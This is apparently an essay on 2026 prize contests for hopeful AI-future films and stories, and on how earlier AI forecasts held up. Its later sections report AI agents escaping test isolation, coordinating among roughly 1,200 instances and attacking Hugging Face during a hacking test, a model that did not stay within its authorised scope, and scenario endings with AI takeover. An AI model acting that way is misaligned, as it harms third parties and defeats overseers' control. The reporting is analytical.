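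Patel wanted to hire a research collaborator and thought essays would tell him more than résumés, so he had a practical reason to reward clear thinking over agreement with his own views. He received more than 600 essays, according to *Blog prize winners*.

Jassi Pannu, who works on biosecurity at Johns Hopkins University, won with a plan for the OpenAI Foundation to end the airborne spread of disease. She would spend $5 billion on testing lamps whose ultraviolet light kills germs but is thought to be safe for people, $15 billion on guaranteed orders for them, $15–25 billion on installing them in places such as hospitals and schools, and $3–5 billion on building political support. Governments would take over once pilots in three rich countries had cut transmission by at least 40%.

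This is close to a good scenario because it has an actor with money, specific dates, and a measurable result. The four budgets add up to $38–50 billion, a little less than the $40–60 billion she gives as the total. The more important problem is that she doesn't say what the foundation should do if the trials fail. Patel hadn't asked for that, but a ten-year plan could easily run into setbacks.

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, took second place with advice for countries outside the AI supply chain. He expects AI to replace human labour entirely, after which investment will flow to countries where it is safe and productive. He therefore recommends that governments keep politics stable, cut taxes on capital, repeal licensing laws and break up unions that protect workers from AI. He doubts that many governments will do this.

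One reader objected that such policies had failed almost everywhere, and that opening the economy this way in a large country like Nigeria would destroy jobs faster and cause social disruption. The first claim is too broad to settle in a comment, but the second is a real problem for Erdil's plan, which depends on stability. He doesn't explain why millions of people who have just lost their wages and their unions wouldn't threaten the government. He could have answered this by proposing a way to share the returns on the investment, but he doesn't.

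Patel's question only required him to describe the policy. The Future of Life Institute's 2022 brief would also have required him to write about one person's day in the resulting country and say how its wealth was distributed, and he would probably have noticed the problem while doing either.

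## Prizes for hopeful films and stories

Erdil described a policy without showing anyone living under it. The Future Vision XPRIZE of 2026, by contrast, produced three-minute films about people in a better future, with very little room to explain how the world got there. Two smaller contests that year, the Protopian Prize and GPU World, paid for written work and gave entrants more space. Each started from a different assumption about how AI develops.

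### Three minutes and twelve pages

XPRIZE's *Lights, Camera, Moonshot* describes the film contest as the organisation's first use of its prize model for storytelling, but XPRIZE had already run the "Seat 14C" contest in 2017. Entrants submitted a three-minute trailer or short film and a treatment (a prose outline of the full film) of up to 12 pages. The contest was open for submissions from March to 15 August and received more than 2,500 entries.

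Peter Diamandis, who founded XPRIZE, wanted films in the spirit of Star Trek. In *Peter Diamandis offers $3.5 million to filmmakers*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that Diamandis was tired of the doomsday scenarios in films such as *Terminator* and *Ex Machina*. The article's full headline describes the prize as money for portraying "AI as the hero—not the villain", but XPRIZE's request was broader. A film about a Mars colony with hardly any AI could have qualified, and one of the four runners-up was called *Nobody Dies on Mars*.

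Most of the $3.5 million went to a single entry. The winner receives $100,000 to develop a screenplay. The other $2.5 million is an equity investment in the feature film, according to *AI-Made Sci-Fi Project The Gifted Wins $2.5M Future Vision XPRIZE* (Mega, 2026). An equity investor buys a share of the film and hopes to profit, so the judges had some reason to prefer a vision of the future that could sell tickets. Each runner-up received $100,000, and XPRIZE (2026) also promised $10,000 to each of ten finalists.

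Entrants could make their films with actors, animation, AI or a mixture. Observer reported that they could use AI for anything except writing the script, because Diamandis wanted the films to have "human spirit and purpose". It is hard to see how XPRIZE could have checked whether AI wrote a treatment, and every contest that accepts text now has the same problem.

### Whether plausibility counted

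In its announcement, XPRIZE asked for "compelling, hopeful visions of humanity's technology-enabled future". A film could meet that description without being plausible. Internshala's *Sci-Fi film competition*, a listing on an Indian internship site, summarises the guidelines in more detail. According to the listing, the jury wanted bold, visually ambitious stories in which humanity flourishes, perhaps by dealing with climate change or exploring space. Characters could face villains and "real human costs" as long as people figured it out in the end. These guidelines are more grown-up than the "Seat 14C" criteria, but they don't mention plausibility either.

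Both documents summarise a longer set of rules, so plausibility may still have been a factor in the judging. Individual judges may also have considered it, such as Neil deGrasse Tyson, an astrophysicist on the final panel who is well known for correcting the science in films.

The format made plausibility hard to reward. A three-minute trailer with constant narration fits about 450 words, roughly half the length of one day-in-the-life story from the 2022 contest, so any explanation of how the world changed had to go into the treatment. The 2,500 entries could have included up to 30,000 pages of treatments and 125 hours of trailers. The organisers had chosen a top 50 by the end of August, about two weeks after the deadline. Unless most entries arrived early, reviewers probably relied more on the trailers than on the treatments.

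XPRIZE added a note to its announcement acknowledging concerns about the judging and the content of some videos. It removed from its YouTube playlist the videos it considered inconsistent with its values. XPRIZE said that a partner was managing the review and that XPRIZE had not been directly involved in judging so far, but would take an active role in the final phases. *Future Vision XPRIZE* (Kelley, 2026) lists XPRIZE, Google and the talent-management company Range Media Partners as the three organisations that picked the top 50. The two accounts are consistent if XPRIZE wrote its note before the top 50 were picked.

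After 98% of entries had been eliminated, the public chose between pairs of the remaining 50 films, and the organisers used those choices to rank them for a $50,000 audience award. Kelley found that the 50 included films about cities, longevity, memory, oceans, robots and first contact with aliens.

### "The Gifted"

The winning film is about an 11-year-old boy who tries to rebuild his dead mother from what she left behind, including her texts, voice and diary. According to *Filmmaker Jeff Synthesized Wins Future Vision XPRIZE With 'The Gifted'* (2026), something emerges across the town's networks that "quietly cares for his entire community". The film won both the jury's grand prize, announced in Los Angeles on 25 September 2026, and the audience award.

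According to the Albanian news report *Filmi i shkurtër i prodhuar me AI «The Gifted» fiton garën inauguruese*, independent filmmaker Jeff Synthesized directed, edited and scored *The Gifted* alone, and the AI in the film only asks questions and never gives orders. Synthesized believes that the greatest promise of technology lies in empathy and human connection. In the published summaries, the film's hope comes from people who were alone having someone to look out for them, rather than from wealth or very long lives.

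The first half of this future is close to the present, since software can already copy a voice from a short recording and imitate how a person writes. The second half is much harder to believe. For example, to notice that an elderly neighbour has stopped taking her heart pills, the AI would need her pharmacy records or a camera in her kitchen, and somebody would have to give it access. If nobody did, the neighbour could fairly describe the same events as an intrusion into her private life by an unauthorised copy of a dead woman.

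Audiences in 2026 had a reason to think of that version. *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Finn, 2026) opens with recent revelations that advanced models had escaped their secure test environments and hacked into other companies' systems. Grief played no part in those incidents, but a viewer who has read about them may find the AI in Synthesized, which emerges across a town's networks, less soothing than it was meant to be.

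The rule that the AI only asks questions also protects people's freedom to decide less than it seems to, because a question leaves the decision with a person only if they find it easy to go against what it suggests. A boy who hears "Do you really want to go out tonight?" in his mother's voice may stay at home as surely as if she had forbidden him to go.

A full-length film could make good drama out of all this, perhaps with a town meeting where people vote on whether to keep the AI. Part of the prize pays for developing the screenplay of Synthesized, so there is still time to write such a scene. But the judges chose a future whose institutions may not have been written down yet.

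### The Protopian Prize

Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, coined the word "protopia" for a future that gets a little better each year without becoming perfect. He was a judge for the Protopian Prize, whose organisers define a protopian future as "workably better than today" and want continuous, incremental progress instead of revolutionary leaps. Metagov, a group that studies self-government online, hosted the contest with the Public AI Network from 1 May to 31 July 2026.

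Writers submitted unpublished short stories of 500 to 6,000 words in one of two categories, each with a $5,000 prize. The Public AI category was for stories about AI that people develop for public benefit, for example under collective ownership. The Democratic Futures category was for stories about institutions and tools that give people more control over their society. Karl Schroeder, a science-fiction writer and one of the judges, asked in *Forget Saving the World. Tell Us What 'Better' Looks Like* for futures that improve "because of concrete actions we know we can take". He warned entrants not to pander to his ideas.

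Metagov's *Seminar*, the announcement of the launch event, asks for a positive future and "actionable steps to get us there". One of its suggested questions was which laws, institutions or incentives would make AI add to people's abilities instead of taking their jobs. This comes much closer to requiring a path to the hopeful future than anything in XPRIZE's announcement.

A story that took the request literally might follow a public library (an invented example) that starts running an AI in 2028 to help people fill in housing forms. The AI gets a rule about lodgers wrong, and a family loses its flat. The council argues for a year about whether to shut the service down, then pays for two advisers to check every form that could lead to an eviction. By 2035 a dozen other libraries have copied the arrangement, and one has dropped it because of the cost. A reader can see who acted at each step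 and why, and the improvement on today is one that a housing officer could recognise.

With this approach, a reader might not notice the progress made by 2035. If life gets 1% better each year, it is about 9% better by then and almost three times as good after a century. A writer who wants gradual progress and a striking setting is therefore likely to choose a distant date, and then has to explain what happened in many more years or leave most of them out.

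Metagov has chosen its first winners and arranged an online reading for them, called the Protopian Prize showcase. Searches turned up one of the honoured stories, *Heal the Game* (Rosenbaum, 2026), the runner-up in Democratic Futures. Metagov published the story on 17 November 2026. It is set in about 2130, in an American factory town that had declined into methamphetamine, fentanyl and fantasies of the apocalypse but has since partly recovered. Free high-speed trains run along the river under the Revolutionary Order of the Siblings of the Track, solar panels on the hills generate more power than anyone there needs, and a fifty-storey farm provides food and meaningful work.

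The narrator sounds somewhat doubtful in the opening, a tone that many hopeful scenarios lack. He or she calls this combination of trade, power and food "our age's answer to everything" and qualifies the town's revival with "such as it was". A world that has met everyone's material needs but still has something wrong with it is more believable and more interesting.

Its economics are less workable. The nearest big city gave the town its farm, which arrived ready-made by airship thirty years earlier. The gift means the town didn't have to raise the money, but the writer still has to explain why the city's voters agreed to pay for it. Denkenberger's complaint about artificially lit farms in the d/acc scenario may also apply, although a town with far too much electricity is at least a sensible place for one.

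### One chip for every person

The third contest, GPU World's *What if the world had one GPU per person?*, removed most of the uncertainty about AI by specifying how it develops. Entrants must assume that the abilities of the best AI models stop improving on 1 September 2026. The models get faster and cheaper but never become superhuman. Factories keep making graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run these models, and by 2040 there is the equivalent of one for each of 8 billion people. Everyone then has constant access to an AI about as good as Anthropic's Fable or OpenAI's Sol, two leading models of mid-2026.

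Entries could be fiction or nonfiction, from 1,000 to 5,000 words. The organisers offered $100,000 in prizes: $40,000 for first place, $20,000 for second, $12,000 for third and $4,000 for each of seven other finalists. They allowed AI-written text but discouraged it and asked entrants to disclose it, warning that such entries look especially alike when judges read them together. After a pre-screening, the ten best entries would go to three judges: Matt Huang of the investment firm Paradigm, the writer Gwern Branwen, and the novelist Neal Stephenson, who also judged the Future Vision XPRIZE. The deadline was 31 October 2026, and GPU World planned to announce the winners in December.

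Unlike the other two contests, this one does not require entries to be hopeful. The organisers suggest patient tutors and excellent AI doctors as subjects, but also tireless AI surveillance and the end of social media in its current form. They call this future "mundane". An entry arguing that cheap AI for everybody would be miserable can still win.

The premise can be checked with simple arithmetic. GPU World puts current production of suitable chips at a few million a year. If factories made 5 million a year from 2026 through 2040, they would produce 75 million, or about one for every hundred people. To reach the equivalent of 8 billion over the same period, effective output would have to grow from that 5 million by about 58% a year, through extra factories, better chips and more efficient software combined.

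Electricity is a tighter limit. Nvidia's B300, the chip GPU World uses as its yardstick, draws more than a kilowatt. Eight billion of them running continuously would need at least 8 terawatts, while the world's power stations now produce about 3.5 terawatts on average. So most of the growth has to come from doing the same work with less power. The brief allows this because it refers to equivalents, but an entry that put an actual B300 in every home would need more electricity than its world could supply.

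Constant access to AI is also a bigger change than a cheap chatbot. A year has 8,760 hours, more than four times what a full-time employee works. If everyone had an AI that worked around the clock and did even a tenth as much useful work per hour as an office worker, the world would gain the equivalent of more than 3 billion full-time office workers. An entrant who writes only about better homework help would miss most of the consequences.

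Like GPU World, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, thought of asking for believable futures without requiring good ones. It planned a competition for fiction about "plausible near-term futures shaped by advanced AI", and was considering prizes of up to $25,000 and help with publication. In April 2026, its *Express interest for our upcoming fiction competition* was still only a form for interested writers, and it isn't clear that the contest ever opened.

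### What each premise makes easy and hard

| Contest | Starting assumption | Easier to imagine | Harder to imagine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future Vision XPRIZE | Technology helps people reach a better future, at no fixed date | A moving scene, a new machine, a rescued planet | Laws, budgets and other slow causes |
| Protopian Prize | Progress comes in small, achievable steps | Local institutions, setbacks, partial success | Sudden change, including AI that outstrips people within a few years |
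| GPU World | The best AI stops improving and everyone has it by 2040 | Prices, habits, life in poor countries | Breakthroughs that need better AI, and the politics of a halt |

The differences are clearest when the subject is the same. For example, an XPRIZE trailer about a village 60 kilometres from the nearest doctor might show a girl holding up her phone at night, an AI recognising her brother's meningitis, and a drone arriving with antibiotics at dawn. The sequence would take 40 seconds and leave out who owns the drone.

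A protopian story about the village would more naturally focus on the nurse, who isn't allowed to prescribe on an AI's advice. After a child dies waiting for treatment, the district health committee has to decide whether to change that. The story might end with a rule that lets her prescribe six common drugs on an AI's advice.

Under GPU World's premise, everybody in the village has had the AI for years. Diagnosis is free, but the village is still short of drugs, blood tests and people who can set a broken leg. The AI makes the same kinds of mistakes it made in 2026, so the villagers have had 14 years to learn when to distrust it. Writers who assume that AI keeps improving can rarely describe this kind of experience, because in their stories each system is replaced before anyone gets used to it.

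GPU World achieves this by skipping the hardest part of the Tool AI scenario. An entrant doesn't have to explain who stopped AI from improving, how they prevented rivals from continuing, or why the halt lasted while computing power became hundreds of times more plentiful. That growth would normally make a limit harder to enforce, as it would in the Tool AI scenario. The premise works well for studying how a technology spreads, but it doesn't address whether such a 2040 could happen.

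The Protopian Prize contains a milder assumption of the same kind. Metagov asked for incremental progress, which made fast-moving AI an awkward subject, although it didn't tell writers that AI would stop improving. Someone who expects AI to replace most human labour by 2035 would have to leave that out or write about a place that had avoided it.

### Who pays for optimism

Google and Salesforce, which both sell AI, backed the Future Vision XPRIZE, a contest for films in which technology turns out well. A sceptic could reasonably call the films advertising.

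The companies did more than fund the contest. In its launch post, Google recommended its own video tool, Flow, to entrants. It also helped choose the top 50, and one of its vice presidents, Mira Lane, sat on the final panel with John Zissimos, Salesforce's chief brand officer. The ceremony shared its stage with a $2 million hackathon for people building with Google's AI tools. Another sponsor was ARK Invest, which invests in companies that hope to profit from disruptive innovation. Its founder, Cathie Wood, wrote that the contest asked creators to "show us the upside" of such innovation.

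Google also benefits from how the winning film was made, whatever its plot. One person working alone with AI won $2.5 million in production funding while Hollywood is arguing fiercely about AI in filmmaking. This doesn't show that anyone judged unfairly, but sponsors' interests can affect even a fair contest through who writes the brief and which 50 films make the first cut.

Diamandis argues in defence that Hollywood's bleak stories already dominate and do harm. "If that's people's vision of the future, why would you want to live there?" he asked Observer. He expects growing fear of AI to cause serious social unrest, and he hopes to "flood" YouTube with positive visions.

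He has a point about films on AI, which usually show the machine turning on people, but he overstated it when he challenged Quiroz-Gutierrez to name one positive film about technology. In *The Martian* (2015), an astronaut survives by engineering and growing potatoes, and Star Trek, his own model, has had more than a dozen films. His main evidence that stories matter is the effect Star Trek had on him as a boy. He went on to found more than 25 companies, so researchers testing whether hopeful stories change behaviour need to study more typical people.

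The defence also doesn't resolve the objection, because someone can agree that there are too many bleak films and still mind who selects the cheerful ones. People also have reasons to fear AI that don't come from films. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that the payments company Block had laid off 4,000 employees the month before the launch, and that its chief executive had cited the capabilities of AI tools.

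Sponsors who don't sell AI have preferences too. The Public AI Network co-hosted a contest whose guidance favoured "collective rather than corporate ownership", so a writer who believed companies would run AI better had little reason to enter that category. GPU World's judges include Huang, whose firm backs the contest, and Branwen, whose website hosts the page of the other backer, Guardian Angel Intelligence. But the Future Vision XPRIZE had 350 times as much money as the Protopian Prize's two awards together, and only the XPRIZE winner is in line for a feature film.

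A sponsor can still pay for work that conflicts with its interests, as Shell did in 2000 with Douglass's letter from a world of obsolete oil rigs. GPU World's rules would also allow first prize to go to a story in which a chip for every person leads to total surveillance. XPRIZE's announcement is more restrictive. A film about a country that rejects AI and does well without it would be hopeful, but its maker would have to persuade a panel that included Google and Salesforce executives that it showed a "technology-enabled future".

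## How dated scenarios compare with what happened

GPU World assumes that the best AI would stop improving on 1 September 2026, and that assumption was out of date within a month. On the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several tests of AI models, the top models scored 53 on 7 September, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 by 29 September. GPU World did not present the assumption as a forecast. But many scenario writers choose dates they hope readers will believe, and some of those dates have now passed.

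The Future of Life Institute told its 2022 entrants that "worldbuilding is not prediction", so they were not promising that events would happen on the dates they gave. Wrong dates are still useful if they show which parts of the future people tend to get wrong.

### A timeline from the 2022 contest

*A year-by-year timeline to 2045*, a post on the futurist David Wood's blog dw2 (2022), gives the full timeline from his contest entry. He doesn't mention winning a prize. The table covers every event he dated to 2022–2026 and splits compound events into separate claims.

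| Year | Wood's claim | Kind | Outcome by early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Mid-term elections leave US government log-jammed | Institutions | Happened |
| 2022 | A major stablecoin collapses and does wide damage | Economy | Happened |
| 2023 | AI-driven fake news sets off riots that kill over 10,000 | Disaster or conflict | Did not happen |
| 2023 | The G7 becomes a group of 16 democracies | Institutions | Did not happen |
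| 2024 | South Korea starts a trial of nationwide basic income | Institutions | Later, and only in some rural counties |
| 2024 | Terrorists release an engineered virus | Disaster or conflict | Did not happen |
| 2024 | Iran and Israel fight a cyber war | Disaster or conflict | Happened, but with missiles too |
| 2025 | Floods and storms kill tens of thousands in both North America and Europe | Disaster or conflict | Did not happen |
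| 2025 | Governments rush through a major geo-engineering trial | Institutions | Did not happen |
| 2025 | The US gets a cabinet-level Secretary for the Future | Institutions | Did not happen |
| 2025 | More US states adopt ranked-choice voting | Institutions | Did not happen |
| 2026 | A song made entirely by AI tops the hit parade | AI capability | Earlier, on a minor chart |
| 2026 | Popular opposition brings down Russia's president | Institutions | Has not happened |

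Three of the 13 claims came true on time, one came true early, and one came true late in a much smaller form. The other eight have not come true. Wood's best call was the collapse of a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency meant to hold a steady price. TerraUSD collapsed in May 2022, about four weeks after he submitted his entry. Some of the other marks are generous. For example, the AI song topped an American chart of country-music downloads in November 2025, which can take only a few thousand sales.

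Wood's predictions about institutions were his least accurate. Of his seven claims about them, only the claim that American government would get stuck came true on time. Voting reform moved in the opposite direction from his prediction, with voters in several states rejecting ranked-choice voting in 2024.

The table has only one AI capability. Adding items that aren't due yet would make AI seem ahead of schedule whether or not it is, because some could already count as early but none could count as late. For example, Wood put a convincing pass of the Turing test, in which a machine has to seem human in conversation, in 2033. In 2025 Jones and Bergen, researchers at the University of California, San Diego, reported that people took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute tests. That looks eight years early, although Wood's AI also had to impress its staunchest critics.

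Wood's yearly figures are more accurate than his events, mostly because he carried existing figures forward. He wrote that 38% of working-age Americans would be neither working nor looking for work in 2024. In official statistics, about 37% of people aged 16 and over were outside the labour force that year, much as in 2022. His figure rises to 58% in 2033 and 96% in 2040, and we can test his view of how AI affects work only against those later years.

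### Crises that lead to reform

Most of the disasters in the first five years of Wood's scenario lead to improvements. The riots make people take seriously a set of principles for governing technology that Wood himself had proposed. After the virus and the cyber war, countries make international commitments to prevent similar events. The storms and the row over geo-engineering produce new determination to tackle climate change.

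The stablecoin collapse is the only case where people can check both the predicted event and the predicted reaction. Wood expected the collapse to make people more aware of the dangers of flawed financial systems. The United States passed a law on stablecoins in July 2025, but that was more than three years after TerraUSD failed, and the law's supporters wanted to promote stablecoins as well as make them safer.

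"Peace Through Prophecy", the second-place world by Jackson Wagner, Diana Gurvich and Holly Oatley, uses the same mechanism on a larger scale. Wagner describes its three acts in a Future of Life Institute interview. First, governments and companies experiment freely, and growth is fast. Then American and Chinese military AI systems misread each other's movements, and for a while each country believes the other is invading. Because of the scare, governments sign the Delhi Accords, under which they research AI safety together and suppress advanced AI development elsewhere.

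In Wagner's scenario, the near-war happens in 2038 and the accords follow in 2040. Real governments got a milder warning in July 2026, when a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. By the end of September, OpenAI had paused training of its latest models, and the heads of six technology companies had signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described the accord as a promise to "self-police". It is voluntary, which makes it far weaker than anything in Wagner's Delhi. A near-war would probably frighten governments more than a hacked company did, but a writer who uses a crisis this way should still allow for a slow or weak response.

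In the same world, China encourages local governments to automate their administration with AI in 2024. Many actually did so in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model. In the story, this leads towards government by prediction market, but there is no sign of that yet.

Other teams imagined the same years very differently. Team Harmonic AGI wrote that parts of the AI field would turn in 2022 from optimising speed and points to learning "harmonization", which did not happen. *World Building Contest*, a planning page for an entry, puts the public announcement of AGI in late 2026. Most people in 2022 would have found that date implausible, but it is now at least debatable. In September 2026 the Spanish newspaper Expansión published an article headlined "AGI has arrived", though the researcher Gary Marcus disputed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra qualified. The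 Cambridge team's world has AGI in about 2040, and its main early event, CSER's "vast increase" in alignment funding, isn't due until the late 2020s.

### "What 2026 looks like"

Kokotajlo wrote his scenario in August 2021, when GPT-3 was the best-known language model and few people outside the field had used one. He described each year in turn and tried to predict it accurately, so it is fairer to score his predictions than a contest entrant's. The table lists six of his clearest claims.

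| Year | Kokotajlo's claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies turn language models into chatbots that are fun but erratic | Happened (ChatGPT, November 2022) |
| 2022 | Several companies have giant models trained on images and video as well as text | Later, mostly from 2023 |
| 2023 | The largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train | Roughly happened (OpenAI said GPT-4 cost over $100 million) |
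| 2024 | Companies refine their models and don't train much bigger ones | Largely happened |
| 2025 | AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts | Earlier (Meta's Cicero, November 2022) |
| 2026 | The age of the AI assistant begins | Happened, arguably in 2025 |

Four of these happened roughly on time, one came early and one came late. The record is impressive, but people remember these claims partly because they came true. Kokotajlo also expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to divide the internet along political lines. That prediction is much harder to judge, because people had already begun moving to friendlier platforms before 2021 and most still use the same few search engines.

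Together, Wood and Kokotajlo made seven claims about AI capabilities in these lists, and all seven came true in some form. Of Wood's seven claims about institutions, one came true, one partly came true and five did not. These results don't establish that technology is more predictable than politics. Six of the AI claims are Kokotajlo's and all the institutional ones are Wood's, so Kokotajlo may simply be the better forecaster. His six also come from a list chosen with hindsight, while Wood's list is complete. The lists contain only one economic claim, about the stablecoin, and it had nothing to do with AI.

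### "AI 2027" and its pace

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and then improves rapidly. In one of its two endings, AI kills everyone. When they graded their predictions for 2025, they estimated that progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and later revised this to about 75%.

To calculate a pace, a grader takes a quantity that the scenario tracks, such as the length of task that AI can complete, and divides the time the scenario took to reach a given level by the time AI actually took. Suppose (with invented numbers) the scenario has this length at one hour in January and doubles it every four months, so it reaches four hours after eight months. If AI actually takes twelve months to reach four hours, the pace is 8/12, or 67%.

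The score depends on the scale used. A grader who compared hours directly would report 43%, because AI had gained three of the expected seven hours. Comparing dates is usually better for quantities that grow by doubling, because most of the expected gain in hours falls in the last few months.

A grader who uses several measures also has to choose how to combine them. For example, paces of 20%, 80% and 95% have a mean of 65% and a median of 80%.

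The pace calculated from even a single forecast can depend heavily on how its date is read. *AI 2027* predicted that agents would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, by "mid-2025". In late November, Anthropic reported about 66% for Claude Opus 4.5 on a revised version of the test. If "mid-2025" means the end of June, the scenario allowed 88 days from publication for a result that took 235, so progress ran at 37% of the predicted pace. If it means the end of August, the figure is 64%. A ten-point difference between two overall estimates of pace, such as 65% and 75%, is therefore not very informative on its own.

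Readers can use the pace to adjust the scenario's later dates. In the scenario, by April 2027, 24 months after publication, an American company has built an AI that is better at programming than the best humans. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take about 37 months, until May 2028, and at 75%, about 32 months, until December 2027. These dates assume a constant pace, which is doubtful in a scenario where AI speeds up its own development. If AI begins to automate research late, the resulting acceleration also starts late.

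AI progressed more slowly than Kokotajlo's team expected, but much faster than most participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament expected. However, the tournament's participants were forecasting three years ahead, while the team graded predictions it had made less than one year ahead. Neither record shows that scenario writers as a group predict AI advances too early or too late.

The team's non-profit, the AI Futures Project, has run a four-hour role-playing game more than 30 times, and the results suggest why institutions are difficult to predict even when everyone agrees about the technology. Each game starts in April 2027 of the scenario, because the staff consider it the last point that "feels anywhere close to a robust prediction". From that same start, governments have sometimes let the leading company take over, players have sometimes invaded Taiwan, and a few games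 have ended in world war. Because the players were imagining what governments would do, the results show how much people disagree but can't be used to estimate how often each outcome would occur.

### Prizes for proving the authors wrong

The AI Futures Project also offered its critics $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the authors' minds about an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality rival scenario. It named three existing scenarios that would have met its standard, including *A History of The Future* and *AI and Leviathan*, so writers had a better idea of what the judges wanted than most contest entrants do.

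The project's About page announces the bounties but lists no winners, so it is unclear whether anyone has collected the $2,500. It includes a thank-you to David Abecassis for writing an alternative branch of the scenario but doesn't mention a payment to him. If nobody has won, possible reasons include a prize too small for the effort of writing a long scenario and a standard that is too high. The smaller bounties may have improved the work more, since a reader can find a wrong number in an afternoon.

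### A 2035 that depends on a plateau

The Swiss computer scientist Thilo Stadelmann wrote *AI in 2035* in October 2025 as a hopeful alternative to scenarios of extinction and mass unemployment. He made three assumptions:

1. There are no fundamental leaps towards AGI, and AI agents that are commercially useful in a general sense remain ten years away.
2. Developers learn to design "pro-human" AI, which doesn't diminish qualities such as people's autonomy and relationships.
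3. Within ten years, methods inspired by neuroscience let AI learn continually and cut its need for computing power by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

He called these mild because AI experts consider each at least likely. In his story, investors lose patience between 2025 and 2028, the value of AI start-ups falls sharply, and open models catch up with proprietary ones, which have stagnated. Schools, hospitals and local firms then adopt AI on their own terms. Customers come to prefer AI that respects them, much as shoppers came to prefer organic food. In the 2030s, cheap computing lets a community centre run its own system.

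A year later, the assumption that agents won't be useful until 2035 already looks weak. McKinsey (2026) found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. That figure is self-reported, and an AI company is unusually well placed to use AI, but it is hard to reconcile with the assumption.

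Stadelmann could reply that agents are useful for programming and not yet "in a general sense". Some evidence supports him. In McKinsey's survey, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. Help Net Security reported that when OpenAI's agents successfully completed tasks of four to eight hours, a person still had to intervene more than half the time. So the assumption may hold if "generally useful" means reliable across most kinds of work without supervision. But his scenario also depends on investors being disappointed, and in 2026 they were not. Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend $725 billion on data centres and other investment that year, 77% more than the year before.

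Open models had not caught up either. In September 2026, Xiaomi claimed a score of 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis index for its best open model, twelve points behind Claude Opus 5.5. The plateau in Stadelmann's scenario lasts until 2028, so a crash could still come, and open models could gain on the leaders afterwards. His assumption about continual learning runs to 2035.

The scenario also has a smaller, internal inconsistency. Stadelmann writes that today's AI chips will be worthless about five years after purchase. Yet in his scenario other industries limit the damage from the crash by reusing the chips, and the old data centres still have "continuing value" in the 2030s. The buildings and power connections might keep their value, but by his account the chips wouldn't.

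He explains that he gave the same assumptions to four chatbots, questioned them over several rounds, and cut and edited more than 8,000 words of conversation himself. He was struck by how well their answers fitted together. But the chatbots were trained on much the same text and started from the same assumptions, so their agreement is weak evidence that a plateau was likely.

Some of Stadelmann's hopeful ideas don't require AI progress to plateau. For example, a hospital can insist on AI that doesn't encourage dependence while AI is still improving quickly. A revised scenario could keep these ideas and explain how public buyers get what they want from rich, confident companies. Stadelmann avoided having to explain this by making the companies weak.

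### Whether AI is still a tool

The Existential Hope challenge asked entrants to assume that in 2035 AI is powerful but still a tool under human direction. Events in 2026 make this harder to take for granted. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, investigated the attack on Hugging Face and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. People had given the agents a task but had not told them to attack a real company.

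There is still a good case for the premise, because human direction doesn't require a person to approve every step. An agent can work alone for a week and still be a tool in the sense that matters for most scenarios, as long as it pursues a goal its owner set, stays within its permissions and stops when told. OpenAI said in September 2026 that people still set its research priorities, even though it now has what it calls an automated research intern.

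People also acted when control failed. Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI was competing with several other companies and seeking new investment at the time. Customers have their own reason to demand control, since a bank doesn't want an agent that breaks into other banks. If each failure leads to a pause and better safeguards, and the failures stay small enough to recover from, AI could remain under human direction in 2035 even after a decade of incidents.

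This argument depends on developers noticing each failure in time. OpenAI found the source of the July attack only after Hugging Face had disclosed it. If one company pauses its work, its rivals can also continue theirs, and the September accord has no legal force. People are handing more of the work to AI. Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

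An entrant can therefore accept the premise without being naive, but she has to show that people worked to keep AI under human direction. A sceptical reader in late 2026 would want the timeline to include an agent that went beyond its instructions, the person who noticed, and what people lost by switching it off.

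## How prizes, rules and judges shape the entries

Whether an entrant writes such a timeline depends partly on what the contest pays for. The first table compares what six contests asked of entrants, and the second compares how they paid entrants and judged entries. A dash means that no published rule or number was found.

| Contest | Set in | Entrants must assume | They submit | AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
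| Future of Life Institute, 2022 | 2045 | AGI for at least five years, no major war, a bright future | Timeline, two stories, 14 answers, one artwork | — |
| Open Philanthropy, 2023 | 2043 or later | Nothing, or AGI by 2070 | An essay | — |
| Existential Hope challenge, 2026 | 2035 | AI is still a tool, jobs are disrupted and support lags | Answers on a form, with media | Allowed |
| Future Vision XPRIZE, 2026 | Any date | Technology helps people reach a better future | Three-minute film, treatment of up to 12 pages | Allowed for production |
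| Protopian Prize, 2026 | Any date | Progress is gradual | Story of 500–6,000 words | — |
| GPU World, 2026 | 2040 | The best AI stops improving and everyone has it | Fiction or nonfiction of 1,000–5,000 words | Discouraged, with disclosure requested |

| Contest | Prizes | Judges | Criteria | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | $20,000, 2 × $10,000, 5 × $2,000, 10 × $1,000, more for teams | Unnamed panel, after public comments | Plausible, aspirational, consistent | 144 |
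| Open Philanthropy | 2 × $50,000, 2 × $37,500, 2 × $25,000 | Anonymous staff panel | Changes beliefs (67%), clarifies concepts (33%) | 135 |
| Existential Hope challenge | $5,000, 5 × $1,000 | The organiser's own team | Imagination, grounded ambition, coherence, hopefulness | Probably 80 or fewer, nine days before the deadline |
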